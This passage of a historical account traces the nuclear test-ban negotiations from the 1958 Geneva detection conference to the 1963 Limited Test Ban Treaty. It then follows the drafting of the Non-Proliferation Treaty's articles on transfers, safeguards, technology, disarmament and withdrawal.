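| British | About 170, plus ships | Recognises 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few of those as strong as 1 kiloton |

Fisk tried desperately to find out from Washington whether the British design, which William Penney had presented, left an acceptable risk, but he got no answer. He also suggested a report listing all three designs with their strengths and limits, but Fedorov would sign only a report that recommended one. On 11 August they settled on Penney's.

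The agreed system would put 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union, each with about 30 specialists. Each year it would leave unidentified 20 to 100 tremors equivalent to five kilotons or more, and inspectors could visit the sites of these tremors. They would look for signs such as recent mine shafts, and might have to drill many hundreds of feet to find radioactive material.

Some American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet government wanted a weak detection system so that it could test in secret. Scoville thought the conference had refuted this. The Soviet experts had pressed for a system that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want, and they had accepted foreign staff, inspections and some sampling flights over Soviet territory.

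### New data and the big hole

Eisenhower proposed opening formal talks on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year from that date. All three governments ran large test series before the deadline, and the American series included several underground explosions.

On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, who had led the American delegation in the talks on the IAEA's statute, gave Tsarapkin the results. First movements were harder to read than the experts had thought, and earthquakes as strong as an explosion of a given size were about twice as common. The system designed in Geneva would therefore work only down to about 20 kilotons instead of five. Wadsworth later wrote that the news "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

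The American government presented these findings without proposing any remedy. Jacobson and Stein explain that Eisenhower felt obliged to tell the truth, that opponents of a ban would have leaked the data anyway, and that State Department officials doubted that the divided administration could agree on a reasonable proposal to go with them. Tsarapkin suspected that the Americans were using the findings as a pretext to send ten times as many inspectors.

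A second problem came from theory. At the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban, Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a very large underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. An explosion in solid rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, but the walls of a big enough cavity would only flex and spring back. At the maximum reduction, a 300-kiloton bomb, 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would produce the signal of a one-kiloton bomb in solid rock.

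Hans Bethe, who strongly favoured a ban, had told the experts in 1958 that nobody could muffle an explosion this way. He now accepted Latter's theory and helped to present it to the Soviet scientists, who asked why a government that wanted a treaty was working out how to evade it. American engineers estimated that digging a cavity to muffle only a tenth of a kiloton would take almost a year and cost $3.2 million. By September 1965 the United States had still not tried a muffled nuclear explosion.

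### Two readings of the same records

Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss the new data. Scientists from the two sides met to discuss it in November and December 1959 and disagreed about nearly everything. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Kai-Henrik Barth used the verbatim records to follow the argument.

Much of the technical debate concerned how the yield of an explosion in kilotons, Y, relates to its seismic magnitude, M. Carl Romney, an American seismologist, fitted the data with M = 3.65 + log Y. His Soviet counterpart, Yurii Riznichenko, left out stations at distances where seismic waves arrive unusually weak, and the Soviets preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The two formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, where they give 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong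 ones, the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets expected 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

Barth found that the scientists' positions split entirely by nationality, though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was wise. He found no instructions for the Americans to dispute the Soviet findings, and no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. The data were thin enough to support either reading, and each delegation feared a different mistake. Fedorov wanted to save the 1958 report because a treaty could be based on it. Fisk and his colleagues mistrusted the Soviet government and did not want to promise that a system would catch cheating when it might not.

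The Soviet scientists were closer to the truth about what seismographs could do. In 1959 Romney told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the real number was approximately zero. This does not vindicate the Soviet case as it stood in 1959, because first movements proved as unreliable as the Americans had said. Seismologists solved the problem by comparing waves that travel through the deep earth with waves that travel along its surface, but they discovered this method too late to help the negotiators.

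### How much uncertainty to accept

The experts showed how well networks of 100, 170 or 650 posts would detect tests, and they also showed that more posts would mean fewer inspections. They could not determine scientifically which network was good enough, because that depended on how much a country could gain from a few small secret tests and how large a chance of being caught would deter it.

The American government had not answered those questions when it sent its scientists to Geneva. Bethe had led a study of detection and of a ban's military effects that spring, and the National Security Council discussed it for 45 minutes, with about five spent on detection. The scientists therefore chose the five-kiloton threshold with very little instruction, and Jacobson and Stein criticise the government for leaving that choice to them. Their report also tied negotiators to one design for about three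 years, so they could not easily trade posts for inspections. But without it, such a divided government might never have started talks.

Better data would not have settled the matter either. In March 1962, American and British experts agreed on a joint assessment of what Western seismographs could detect from outside the Soviet Union. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* warned American negotiators that Britain might use the assessment to argue for relying on such national systems. The U.S. government saw no reason in the same conclusions to stop insisting on international control.

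### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only if they exceeded seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with an explosion of about 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of about 30 percent of unidentified seismic events, or some 20 a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government accepted the threshold in March, on condition that both sides also stopped smaller tests for the time being. It wanted politicians to choose the number of inspections.

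| Date | American figure per year | Soviet figure per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | None |
| Autumn 1962 | 8–10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961 and withdrew its offer of inspections that November. The number of inspections the United States wanted fell partly because better seismic records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 estimated earlier.

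The number seven did not come from a calculation, however. William Foster, the head of the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that a country would have to save one or two inspections until the end of the year to deter late cheating, so a quota of three would leave it only one for most of the year. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought five would be enough, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would reportedly have settled for six. In March 1963 American scientists admitted to Congress that they could not estimate how likely an inspection was to identify a secret test, and they had never held a field exercise to find out.

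A compromise on the number of visits would have left two problems unsolved, even though the two sides were only four visits apart and the neutral members of the disarmament committee in Geneva expected the Americans to ask for five. The Soviet negotiators refused to discuss how inspectors would choose a site or what they could do there until the West accepted their number. In Washington, several influential senators already opposed the treaty that Kennedy had offered in 1962, and Senator Hubert Humphrey warned other delegations that the Senate would reject a quota of three.

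### Pugwash

Scientists from both blocs also met unofficially at the Pugwash conferences, which had begun in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. They attended as individuals, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments.

The proposal to monitor a test ban with sealed automatic seismographs, nicknamed "black boxes", can be traced to a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, where three American and three Soviet scientists, including Riznichenko, signed it. In December, at the Geneva talks, the Soviet government proposed such stations and offered to let foreigners help deliver and replace them. Early in 1963 the two governments agreed on three sites in each country, though the Americans wanted at least seven in the Soviet Union.

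Pugwash may have contributed little. An American panel had recommended unmanned stations in 1959, and American diplomats had privately suggested black boxes to the Soviets before the December offer. Western officials believed that the Soviet scientists had brought the idea to London. If so, it did not originate at the conference. None of the American signatories was a seismologist. The two governments never agreed on how many boxes to install, and the treaty they eventually signed did not mention the boxes.

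Personal contacts from Pugwash may also have done some harm. In October 1962 Wiesner told Fedorov, a friend from the conferences, that if the Soviet Union accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably lower its demand. Soviet delegates later said Wiesner had named two or three. Jacobson and Stein write that he did not mean to suggest so few, but American delegates never denied the Soviet version. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his ministers to offer three because he believed the Americans would accept, and that he felt betrayed when they asked for more.

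### A ban without inspectors

Nearly all of the dispute over inspectors concerned underground tests. Countries could detect all but some small explosions in the air or the ocean from outside Soviet territory. Tests in space were harder to detect, but Foster told a Senate subcommittee in 1962 that posts on Soviet soil would improve the chances of detecting them only modestly. A treaty that left out underground tests therefore needed no foreign posts or inspectors.

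Eisenhower suggested a partial ban in April 1959, and the West offered one again in August 1962. Khrushchev refused both times because the Americans could go on testing underground. On 2 July 1963 he dropped his demand for a halt to underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and fallout had reached its highest level after the tests of 1961 and 1962. Each side had also learned most of what it wanted from large explosions, and both hoped to slow the spread of the bomb, an aim they later pursued in the NPT talks.

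American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow in ten days. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that carries it out. It has no verification provisions, so each party monitors the others with its own instruments.

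Kennedy promised an extensive programme of underground tests to win the support of the American military chiefs. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and 113 other countries had signed by the end of 1963, though France and China refused. Fallout dropped sharply, but weapons development hardly slowed. Over the next three decades, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. When diplomats completed a comprehensive ban in 1996, its monitoring system included 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts had proposed in 1958.

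## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: the American-Soviet ban on transferring weapons, 1958–1967

The 1963 test ban made it harder to develop a bomb, but it did not stop a government from getting one from an ally. Ireland had been asking the United Nations to deal with the spread of the bomb since October 1958, when it proposed a committee to study the dangers and recommend measures. The General Assembly did not take up the proposal, according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968).

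### The Irish resolution

Western governments had proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons in August 1957, but only as one part of a larger disarmament package. Ireland treated it as a separate problem, which the American government disliked. According to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret official history, officials feared that a separate agreement might interfere with the nuclear defence of Western Europe, or that the Soviet Union might evade it. The United States reluctantly voted for an Irish resolution in 1959 but voted against another in 1960, when Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway broke with most of their allies to support it.

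In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted a third Irish resolution, which called for a treaty. States with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them, or the information needed to make them, to states that had none. States without nuclear weapons would promise not to make them or acquire control of them. Articles I and II of the NPT set out the same two sets of obligations. Ireland belonged to neither military alliance and had no nuclear arrangements to protect, so it could propose a rule that bound both alliances equally.

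The United States and the Soviet Union could both vote for the text because they understood the word "control" differently. The Americans thought they could station nuclear weapons in allied countries, or even share ownership of them, as long as nobody could fire them without American consent. The Soviet government wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons altogether.

### The NATO fleet

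After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, many Europeans doubted that an American president would defend them if Soviet missiles could hit American cities. Some European governments considered building their own bombs. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter proposed sharing ownership of nuclear weapons with NATO, the Western military alliance, and offered it five submarines armed with nuclear missiles. Later versions of this plan, known as the Multilateral Force, would have had crews from several countries. The American president would keep control through coded locks on the weapons.

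The fleet's supporters in the State Department saw it as a way to prevent proliferation. Selezneva explains in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that they hoped allies with a share in a common force would not want national forces. Among the allies, only West Germany strongly supported the fleet. The US Defense Department considered it redundant and preferred to consult the allies about nuclear planning.

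Soviet officials thought the fleet would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. In December 1964 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Dean Rusk, Herter's successor, that the Soviet Union could not rely on assurances, locks or technical devices, because policy could change them. He had some grounds for this, since the American government wanted to leave open a "European option", under which a future European force might escape the American veto.

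### The two drafts of 1965

The United States and the Soviet Union each put their position into a draft treaty in 1965. The American draft banned transferring nuclear weapons to a state without them only if the transfer put the weapons under that state's "national control". It also banned any step that would increase the number of states and organisations able to use nuclear weapons independently. The Soviet draft banned transfers to groups of states as well, and any right to take part in owning, controlling or using the weapons.

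| Question | American draft, 17 August | Soviet draft, 24 September |
|---|---|---|
| Could NATO members jointly own a nuclear fleet? | Yes, if a nuclear power kept its veto | No |
| Could a European force decide by majority vote to use nuclear weapons? | Yes, if an existing nuclear power gave up its own independent force | No |
| Could allied military units receive American nuclear weapons? | Yes, short of national control | No, even under alliance command |
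| Would there be safeguards? | Parties would help to apply them | None mentioned |

Even the British disagreed with the American draft. Their delegate, Lord Chalfont, said publicly that existing nuclear powers should always keep a veto over any Western nuclear force. The Soviet draft was so strict that the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs wondered whether it also threatened the arrangements that kept American weapons in Europe. In November 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union both voted for a UN resolution calling for a treaty without loopholes, but they still disagreed about what counted as a loophole.

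### Why Washington changed course

In the spring of 1964 President Lyndon Johnson wanted to finish the talks on the fleet by the end of the year. Foster, still head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and his deputy Adrian Fisher argued that a non-proliferation treaty could not wait that long. China was about to test a bomb, and in August the agency warned that the world might soon have ten nuclear powers and later twenty.

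China's bomb test in October did not immediately persuade everyone in Washington to oppose proliferation. At a meeting on 23 November, Rusk asked whether the United States should go on opposing it. He wondered why Americans should be the ones who would have to use nuclear weapons against China, and suggested that it might sometimes be desirable for India and Japan to have their own. Defense Secretary McNamara doubted that either could build a suitable deterrent. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, saw no alternative to the existing policy, because any other would mean a loss of American control.

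Two days later Johnson set up a committee on the problem under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary. The Gilpatric Committee recommended a non-proliferation treaty and talks with the Soviet Union on reducing strategic arms. Selezneva writes that many elements of its report later became guidelines, but that the report did not change policy at once. In April 1965 Johnson's senior advisers still supported the fleet, and the August draft left room for it. The committee's influence is hard to measure because Foster's agency was already pressing for a treaty before the committee existed.

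In April 1965 Foster made what seems the best argument for changing course. He wrote that the United States was holding up a treaty to protect a fleet that might never exist, and could end up with neither. By then France was lobbying against the fleet and threatening to leave NATO, and Britain had proposed a different force. In May McNamara suggested a committee in which allies could discuss nuclear planning without owning any weapons. The committee became NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany a voice in planning but not the share in ownership it had hoped for.

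Congress made the fleet even less likely. In January 1966 Senator John Pastore and 55 other senators introduced a resolution supporting efforts to stop proliferation. At the hearings Rusk and McNamara testified that the United States would not give up its veto over the use of nuclear weapons in NATO. The Senate passed the resolution unanimously in May, and in June the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that there was no current military need for more nuclear sharing.

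### Private talks in 1966

That June a Soviet diplomat told the Americans that his government objected to West German "physical access" to nuclear weapons but did not intend to use the treaty to change NATO's existing arrangements. Rusk drafted an article banning physical access. Fisher pointed out that allied troops already transported American weapons and attached them to their own aircraft and missiles. The weapons had locks and officially stayed in American custody, but it would be hard to argue that the troops had no physical access to them.

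The government dropped Rusk's draft, but Foster had already told the disarmament committee in Geneva that allies could not transport the weapons or attach them to aircraft. A military officer in Washington had written Foster's statement, which the U.S. Department of State's history calls "not accurate".

In late July Fisher gave the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, a simpler text, presenting it as a personal idea. It banned transfers to any state without nuclear weapons and did not mention groups of states. Timerbaev, who took part in the later talks, reports that Fisher had instructions not to explain the omission. Roshchin thought the text was a step forward but wanted it to cover groups of states too.

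Rusk and Gromyko met in New York in September, and a small working group began meeting there, usually in Foster's hotel room. On 28 September the group agreed on a ban that covered transfers to states "individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance". Officials in Washington objected, and Johnson rejected the text. According to Rusk's notes, the president did not intend to hand over any weapons, but he would not accept an obligation "to act as if there were no alliance".

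The solution was to ban transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which covered alliances without naming them. Selezneva credits the phrase to Gromyko, but Timerbaev attributes it to Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser. The American record also shows that it came from the American side. Gromyko told Rusk on 10 October that the phrase was not enough, but two days later he advised Moscow not to object to it, and the Soviet government agreed on 10 November. The same day, Foster gave Roshchin a new American draft without the phrase, so the Soviet negotiators had to ask the Americans to restore it.

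On 25 November they offered two versions of Article I. Washington was about to accept the second when Moscow chose the first. Foster recommended accepting Moscow's choice because the two differed little, and that version became Article I almost word for word. Rusk showed it to several NATO foreign ministers in mid-December. Willy Brandt, West Germany's new foreign minister, told him to forget the European option but was not sure he could persuade his cabinet colleagues.

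### Articles I and II, clause by clause

Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices" to any recipient. The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, but American officials told the West Germans that the term meant the warhead and not the missile or aircraft carrying it. "Other nuclear explosive devices" covers nuclear explosives meant for peaceful work, such as moving earth. Fisher had argued that a country that exploded one would be able to make weapons, whatever it called the device.

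"Any recipient" includes other nuclear powers. Fisher and Meeker noticed that the wording would stop the United States from giving Britain a finished bomb, but American law already forbade that.

The treaty also bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring control of the weapons, "directly, or indirectly". In early 1966 the Americans had proposed defining control as the right or ability to fire a weapon without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. The Soviet negotiator objected that this would let an ally own a weapon and have it at its disposal, as long as it could not fire it alone. The treaty does not define control, but it bans the transfer of the weapons themselves as well as control of them. The American government accepted that this ruled out joint ownership of warheads, but still thought allies could jointly own the ships and missiles if a nuclear power kept control of the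 warheads. Fisher, however, expected the Soviet Union to leave the treaty if NATO set up such a force.

The last clause of Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from assisting, encouraging or inducing any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear explosives. It does not forbid them from helping one another, so the United States could keep cooperating with Britain on weapons.

Article II binds the non-nuclear-weapon states to three corresponding promises:

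- not to receive nuclear explosives, or control over them, from anyone;
- not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them;
- not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them.

Article II does not say where manufacture begins. The Soviet draft had also banned preparations for manufacture, and Timerbaev recalls that Sweden, which had done research on atomic weapons until the early 1960s, disliked this. The final article does not mention preparations, enrichment or reprocessing. A state can therefore go a long way towards a bomb without breaking Article II, and the treaty relies on the safeguards in Article III to show whether the state is diverting material.

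Article II also does not forbid non-nuclear-weapon states from helping others build a bomb. Timerbaev blames a lack of foresight, though he notes that Norway had already supplied heavy water for Israel's nuclear programme. But in July 1965 Foster had circulated a draft that forbade such help, so at least some American officials had seen the problem. At a review conference in 1980, several countries proposed stating the obligation explicitly, but most did not want to reopen the text. Timerbaev says that governments came to regard the obligation as implied.

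### American weapons in allied countries

The treaty does not mention weapons that a nuclear-armed state keeps under its own control on an ally's territory. This mattered a great deal to West Germany, where the United States stored 7,000 warheads. The West German government wanted the American interpretation of the treaty put in binding form and made known to the Soviet government.

On 28 April 1967 Foster gave Roshchin a set of questions and answers that the Americans had prepared for their allies. It began from the principle that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, and drew these conclusions:

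- NATO members could consult and plan together on nuclear defence.
- The United States could station weapons in allied countries, because it transferred neither the weapons nor control over them unless it decided to go to war. At that point the treaty "would no longer be controlling".
- A future European federation could inherit the weapons of a member such as Britain, but only if it controlled its own defence and foreign policy on security.

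Foster said he did not need a Soviet comment, but that official opposition would cause very serious problems. Roshchin replied in May that the Soviet Union would not be bound by anyone's unilateral interpretation, but he did not say that any of the answers was wrong. Timerbaev explains that his government considered a European federation unrealistic and had its own reasons to keep the right to station weapons in allied countries.

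The two sides never settled the disagreement. As Selezneva notes, Russia has claimed since 2014 that NATO's nuclear sharing violates Articles I and II. The negotiating record makes it hard to argue that the United States misled Moscow, because Soviet diplomats knew about the arrangements and said privately that they would not insist on banning them. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs was right to warn in 1968 that Soviet silence was not consent.

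Consultations with the allies, chiefly West Germany and Italy, held up the treaty for months. On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts in Geneva, with the article on safeguards left blank.

### Why the rivals cooperated

Timerbaev thinks that the two governments succeeded, even during the Vietnam War, because each came to see that stopping the spread of the bomb served its own security. The Soviet foreign ministry told the Communist Party's leaders that ten countries might soon start making nuclear weapons. Its list included India, Israel, Japan and even Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, and the ministry singled out West Germany as especially dangerous. American officials had similar fears about India, Israel and Sweden.

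French officials suspected another motive. They thought the two powers wanted "to consolidate the current world balance under their dual control", with West Germany as the main loser. France had its own bomb and did not intend to sign, so its officials were not neutral, but good evidence supports part of their view. Timerbaev says that the main Soviet aims in the talks were to prevent the NATO fleet and keep West Germany from nuclear weapons. Rusk told the Italian ambassador that the Germans understood they would break up NATO if they built a bomb. The French account fits American behaviour less well, since Washington spent years defending West German hopes for a share in the fleet, even though this delayed the treaty.

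Foster gave a third reason in a 1964 speech. If smaller countries had nuclear weapons, he said, the great powers would be more likely to get drawn into wars that might otherwise stay local. This is plausible, but it played a smaller part in the American government's internal debates, which were mostly about West Germany, India and NATO. Rusk's doubts in November 1964 came from the opposite worry, that if Asian countries had no bombs of their own, the United States might have to fight a nuclear war for them.

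Both powers wanted a treaty to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and both had voted for the Irish resolution in 1961. The dispute over West Germany caused most of the delay in reaching one, and the two sides agreed within months once the Americans stopped insisting that the treaty allow for the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. Article I also required little change from either power by then. American law already banned the transfer of weapons, and the Soviet Union had ended its nuclear aid to China after the two countries fell out. The states that would give up the right to build a bomb under Article II had taken no part in the New York talks.

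## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: the terms won by states without weapons, 1965–1995

The governments that would have to give up the bomb had stated their terms a year before the New York talks. On 19 November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, by 93 votes to none with five abstentions. Its sponsors, the eight members of the Geneva committee that belonged to neither bloc, wanted a treaty that had no loopholes, was a step towards nuclear disarmament, and set "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between states with and without nuclear weapons. They asked for "acceptable and workable provisions" to make the treaty effective, a phrase vague enough that a delegate in the General Assembly's First Committee asked whether it meant IAEA safeguards.

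The eight had explained in September that by balance they meant that a ban on spreading the bomb should be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to stop the arms race and reduce existing stockpiles. The United States and the Soviet Union voted for the resolution, but neither endorsed that link, according to a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

The joint draft of August 1967 shows what the United States and the Soviet Union offered before other governments had seen a text. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), which American embassies delivered with the draft, described Articles I and II, the bans on transferring and acquiring weapons, as the core. Most changes over the next ten months were to the other articles.

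| Subject | Joint draft, August 1967 | Treaty, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards (Article III) | Left blank | Compulsory, but only for states without nuclear weapons |
| Civil nuclear technology (Article IV) | A right to develop it and to exchange information | The same right, exchange of equipment and materials, and a duty to help |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Statements of intent in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline |
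| Review conferences (Article VIII) | One, after five years | One after five years, then every five years if a majority asks |
| Duration (Article X) | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision on extension |
| Protection against nuclear attack | Nothing | Nothing in the treaty, but a separate Security Council resolution |

### Article III: who would inspect Western Europe

Safeguards took longer to settle than anything else. The difficulty was Euratom, whose inspectors already checked civil nuclear plants in France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Soviet government dismissed this as allies inspecting one another. It wanted IAEA inspectors in all of these countries except France, which had nuclear weapons.

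West Germany and Italy objected to IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, and many of their objections were commercial. They feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that French companies would gain an advantage because France would not have to admit inspectors. According to the disarmament agency's history, Roberto Gaja of the Italian foreign ministry told an American official in September 1967 that the treaty might undermine Euratom, free France from its controls and so draw nuclear investment there. The official doubted that this would happen.

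Japan was not in Euratom but had a similar complaint. Its ambassador in Geneva said that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules, and he wanted inspectors to follow the flow of nuclear material instead of inspecting whole facilities. The West Germans wanted this too, and they took a close interest in the preamble's paragraph supporting the use of instruments at "certain strategic points", which would mean fewer inspectors in their plants. Companies had no seat at the talks, so their governments argued for them.

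In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, the American negotiator George Bunn (2006) writes that, besides their commercial worries, West Germany and Italy doubted whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. A government with such doubts had good reason to talk about industrial spying instead.

Fisher, Foster's deputy at the disarmament agency, suggested a solution in which the IAEA would check the work of Euratom's inspectors without redoing all of it, as an outside accountant checks the work of a company's bookkeepers. Experts from the Euratom countries could not agree on the idea, and by 1967 both delegations in Geneva had instructions not to change their positions.

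Bunn and Timerbaev, who had got to know each other on walks in the mountains near Geneva, discussed the problem anyway. Timerbaev proposed that states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states", which would let Euratom negotiate for its members without the treaty naming it. Two members of each delegation then worked out a draft. Since neither delegation had authority to write one, each reported it to its own capital as the other side's draft. Foster, who also led the American delegation in Geneva, privately told Rusk the truth. Even the disarmament agency's own history presents what seems to be the same text as a Soviet compromise of 1 September 1967.

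The allies argued over the draft for months. In October the Euratom countries agreed on five principles, including that safeguards should apply to nuclear material, not facilities, and that the IAEA should verify Euratom's system. Some officials in Washington wanted to make safeguards voluntary to avoid straining relations with Bonn and Rome. The disarmament agency replied that states such as Egypt and Israel needed compulsory safeguards to remove their suspicions of each other. In January 1968 the Soviet negotiators accepted an American version, after Fisher agreed to say publicly that the IAEA had to be able to satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material.

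Article III requires every state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, under an agreement with the IAEA. It also bars all parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce fissile material, to such states without safeguards. Negotiators left the inspection procedures to later talks in Vienna. The five Euratom countries put off ratifying the treaty until they had safeguards terms they could accept. Bunn says this delay gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom's position.

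The treaty did not require the states with nuclear weapons to admit inspectors. Sweden had proposed that they gradually accept safeguards on their civil plants, and India wanted international controls on every party. The Soviet Union would not have inspectors on its territory, so neither proposal could succeed. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, apart from those with "direct national security significance", and Britain made a similar offer. These offers partly answered the commercial complaint, since American and British companies could now face the same inspectors as their German and Japanese competitors. But the offers were voluntary, and the Soviet government did not join in.

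### Article IV: the right to nuclear technology

The idea of an article on peaceful uses came from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America in 1967. In the August 1967 draft, all parties had an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to take part in exchanges of information. Mexico also wanted other countries to have a duty to help, and obtained most of what it wanted through changes in the autumn of 1967 and May 1968. The final text requires parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment and materials as well as information. Those in a position to do so must also help develop nuclear energy elsewhere, especially in states without nuclear weapons and with consideration for developing regions.

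Italy asked for something more definite. In August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissile material for peaceful use below the world price and that part of the payments go to a UN fund for poor countries. The Americans thought this was too much to concede in return for signatures, and the Soviets also disliked it. Italy then asked for a guaranteed right to obtain fissile material, but Foster replied that the existing wording already covered supply. Supporters had to settle for a sentence in the UN General Assembly resolution commending the treaty. It stated that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials and equipment, but a General Assembly resolution could not oblige anyone to sell them.

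Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, but Brandt, the West German foreign minister, interpreted the right it recognizes as covering both. Western Europe already had both kinds of plant, and Bunn writes that telling the Germans they could do neither was "out of the question" if they were to join. American officials gave Australia much the same interpretation in 1968, telling its government that it could enrich uranium, stockpile fissile material under safeguards and do laboratory research on plutonium metal, but clearly could not build a prototype bomb.

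The Australians had asked because they wanted to know how close they could legally get to a weapon. Officials in Washington understood the danger. The National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), includes a May 1968 paper for the State Department by the political scientist Richard Rosecrance. Rosecrance warned that a country could, without breaking the treaty, reach a state of "nuclear pregnancy", in which it had fissile material and experience with implosion experiments and could quickly assemble a bomb. The Franck committee had seen the same weakness in 1945. The United States accepted it in 1968 because West Germany and Japan, which had the most advanced civil nuclear industries, would probably have rejected a stricter treaty.

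Mexico also secured an article on peaceful nuclear explosions. Articles I and II barred states without nuclear weapons from having nuclear explosive devices, so Article V committed the nuclear powers to make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to them, without charging for research and development. Brazil wanted to develop its own devices and did not sign. Peaceful nuclear explosions never became practical.

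### Article VI: disarmament talks without a deadline

The August draft addressed disarmament only through declarations in its preamble. Mexico was the first to propose a separate article. In the resulting text, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament.

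The two powers refused to name any specific measure in the article, and they removed a reference to a comprehensive test ban from Mexico's proposal. India asked for a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, Spain for a duty to destroy weapons, and Brazil for the savings from disarmament to go to developing countries, all without success. Sweden made smaller requests and won a mention of nuclear disarmament in the article and a line in the preamble recalling the aim of a full test ban. In May 1968 Mexico tried again, proposing talks on halting the manufacture and improvement of nuclear weapons. The State Department objected that verifying a halt would mean "standing guard over every weapon".

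The United States and the Soviet Union also rejected each other's wording. Soviet negotiators proposed a duty to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons, and the Americans proposed limits on strategic missiles. After years of failing to agree on such measures, neither wanted to commit to one in a treaty with a hundred other governments.

The negotiators evidently took the article seriously, or they would not have fought so hard to keep specific promises out of it. The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted by the National Security Archive, finds it amazing that anyone ever did, given how loosely it was written. Many governments wanted a stronger article but were ready to sign without one. Sweden publicly called for parallel talks on a test ban and a production halt, then told the Americans privately that these measures did not have to be adopted together with the treaty.

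### Security assurances

States outside the alliances wanted protection in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. They asked for promises that they would get help if a nuclear power attacked them and that the nuclear powers would not use these weapons against them.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had proposed a promise not to attack treaty members that had no nuclear weapons on their territory. This would have left out West Germany, and the United States refused to distinguish between allies that hosted its weapons and those that did not. The American version covered any state without its own nuclear weapons, unless that state was taking part in an attack backed by a nuclear power. A Soviet diplomat objected that this would protect West Germany despite the American weapons there. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also feared that any such promise would set a precedent for further restrictions.

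The two governments, with Britain, therefore offered only a promise of help outside the treaty. On 19 June 1968 the Security Council passed their resolution by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. The three sponsors declared that they would seek immediate Council action if a nuclear power attacked a treaty member. The UN Charter already required this of them, and American diplomats were told to say that the promise created no new legal obligations. It offered India little protection against the People's Republic of China, which took over China's Council seat and veto in 1971. In 1967 Rusk had told the Soviet foreign minister that he did not want a nuclear war with the Soviet Union just to get India's signature.

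### Article X: withdrawal and the first 25 years

A party can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the Security Council and give its reasons, but does not need their approval. The clause follows the 1963 test ban, with the notice to the Security Council added. Brazil and Romania wanted withdrawal to be simpler. The right to withdraw makes the gap in Article IV more serious, because a country can lawfully build up fissile material under inspection and then leave, as North Korea later did.

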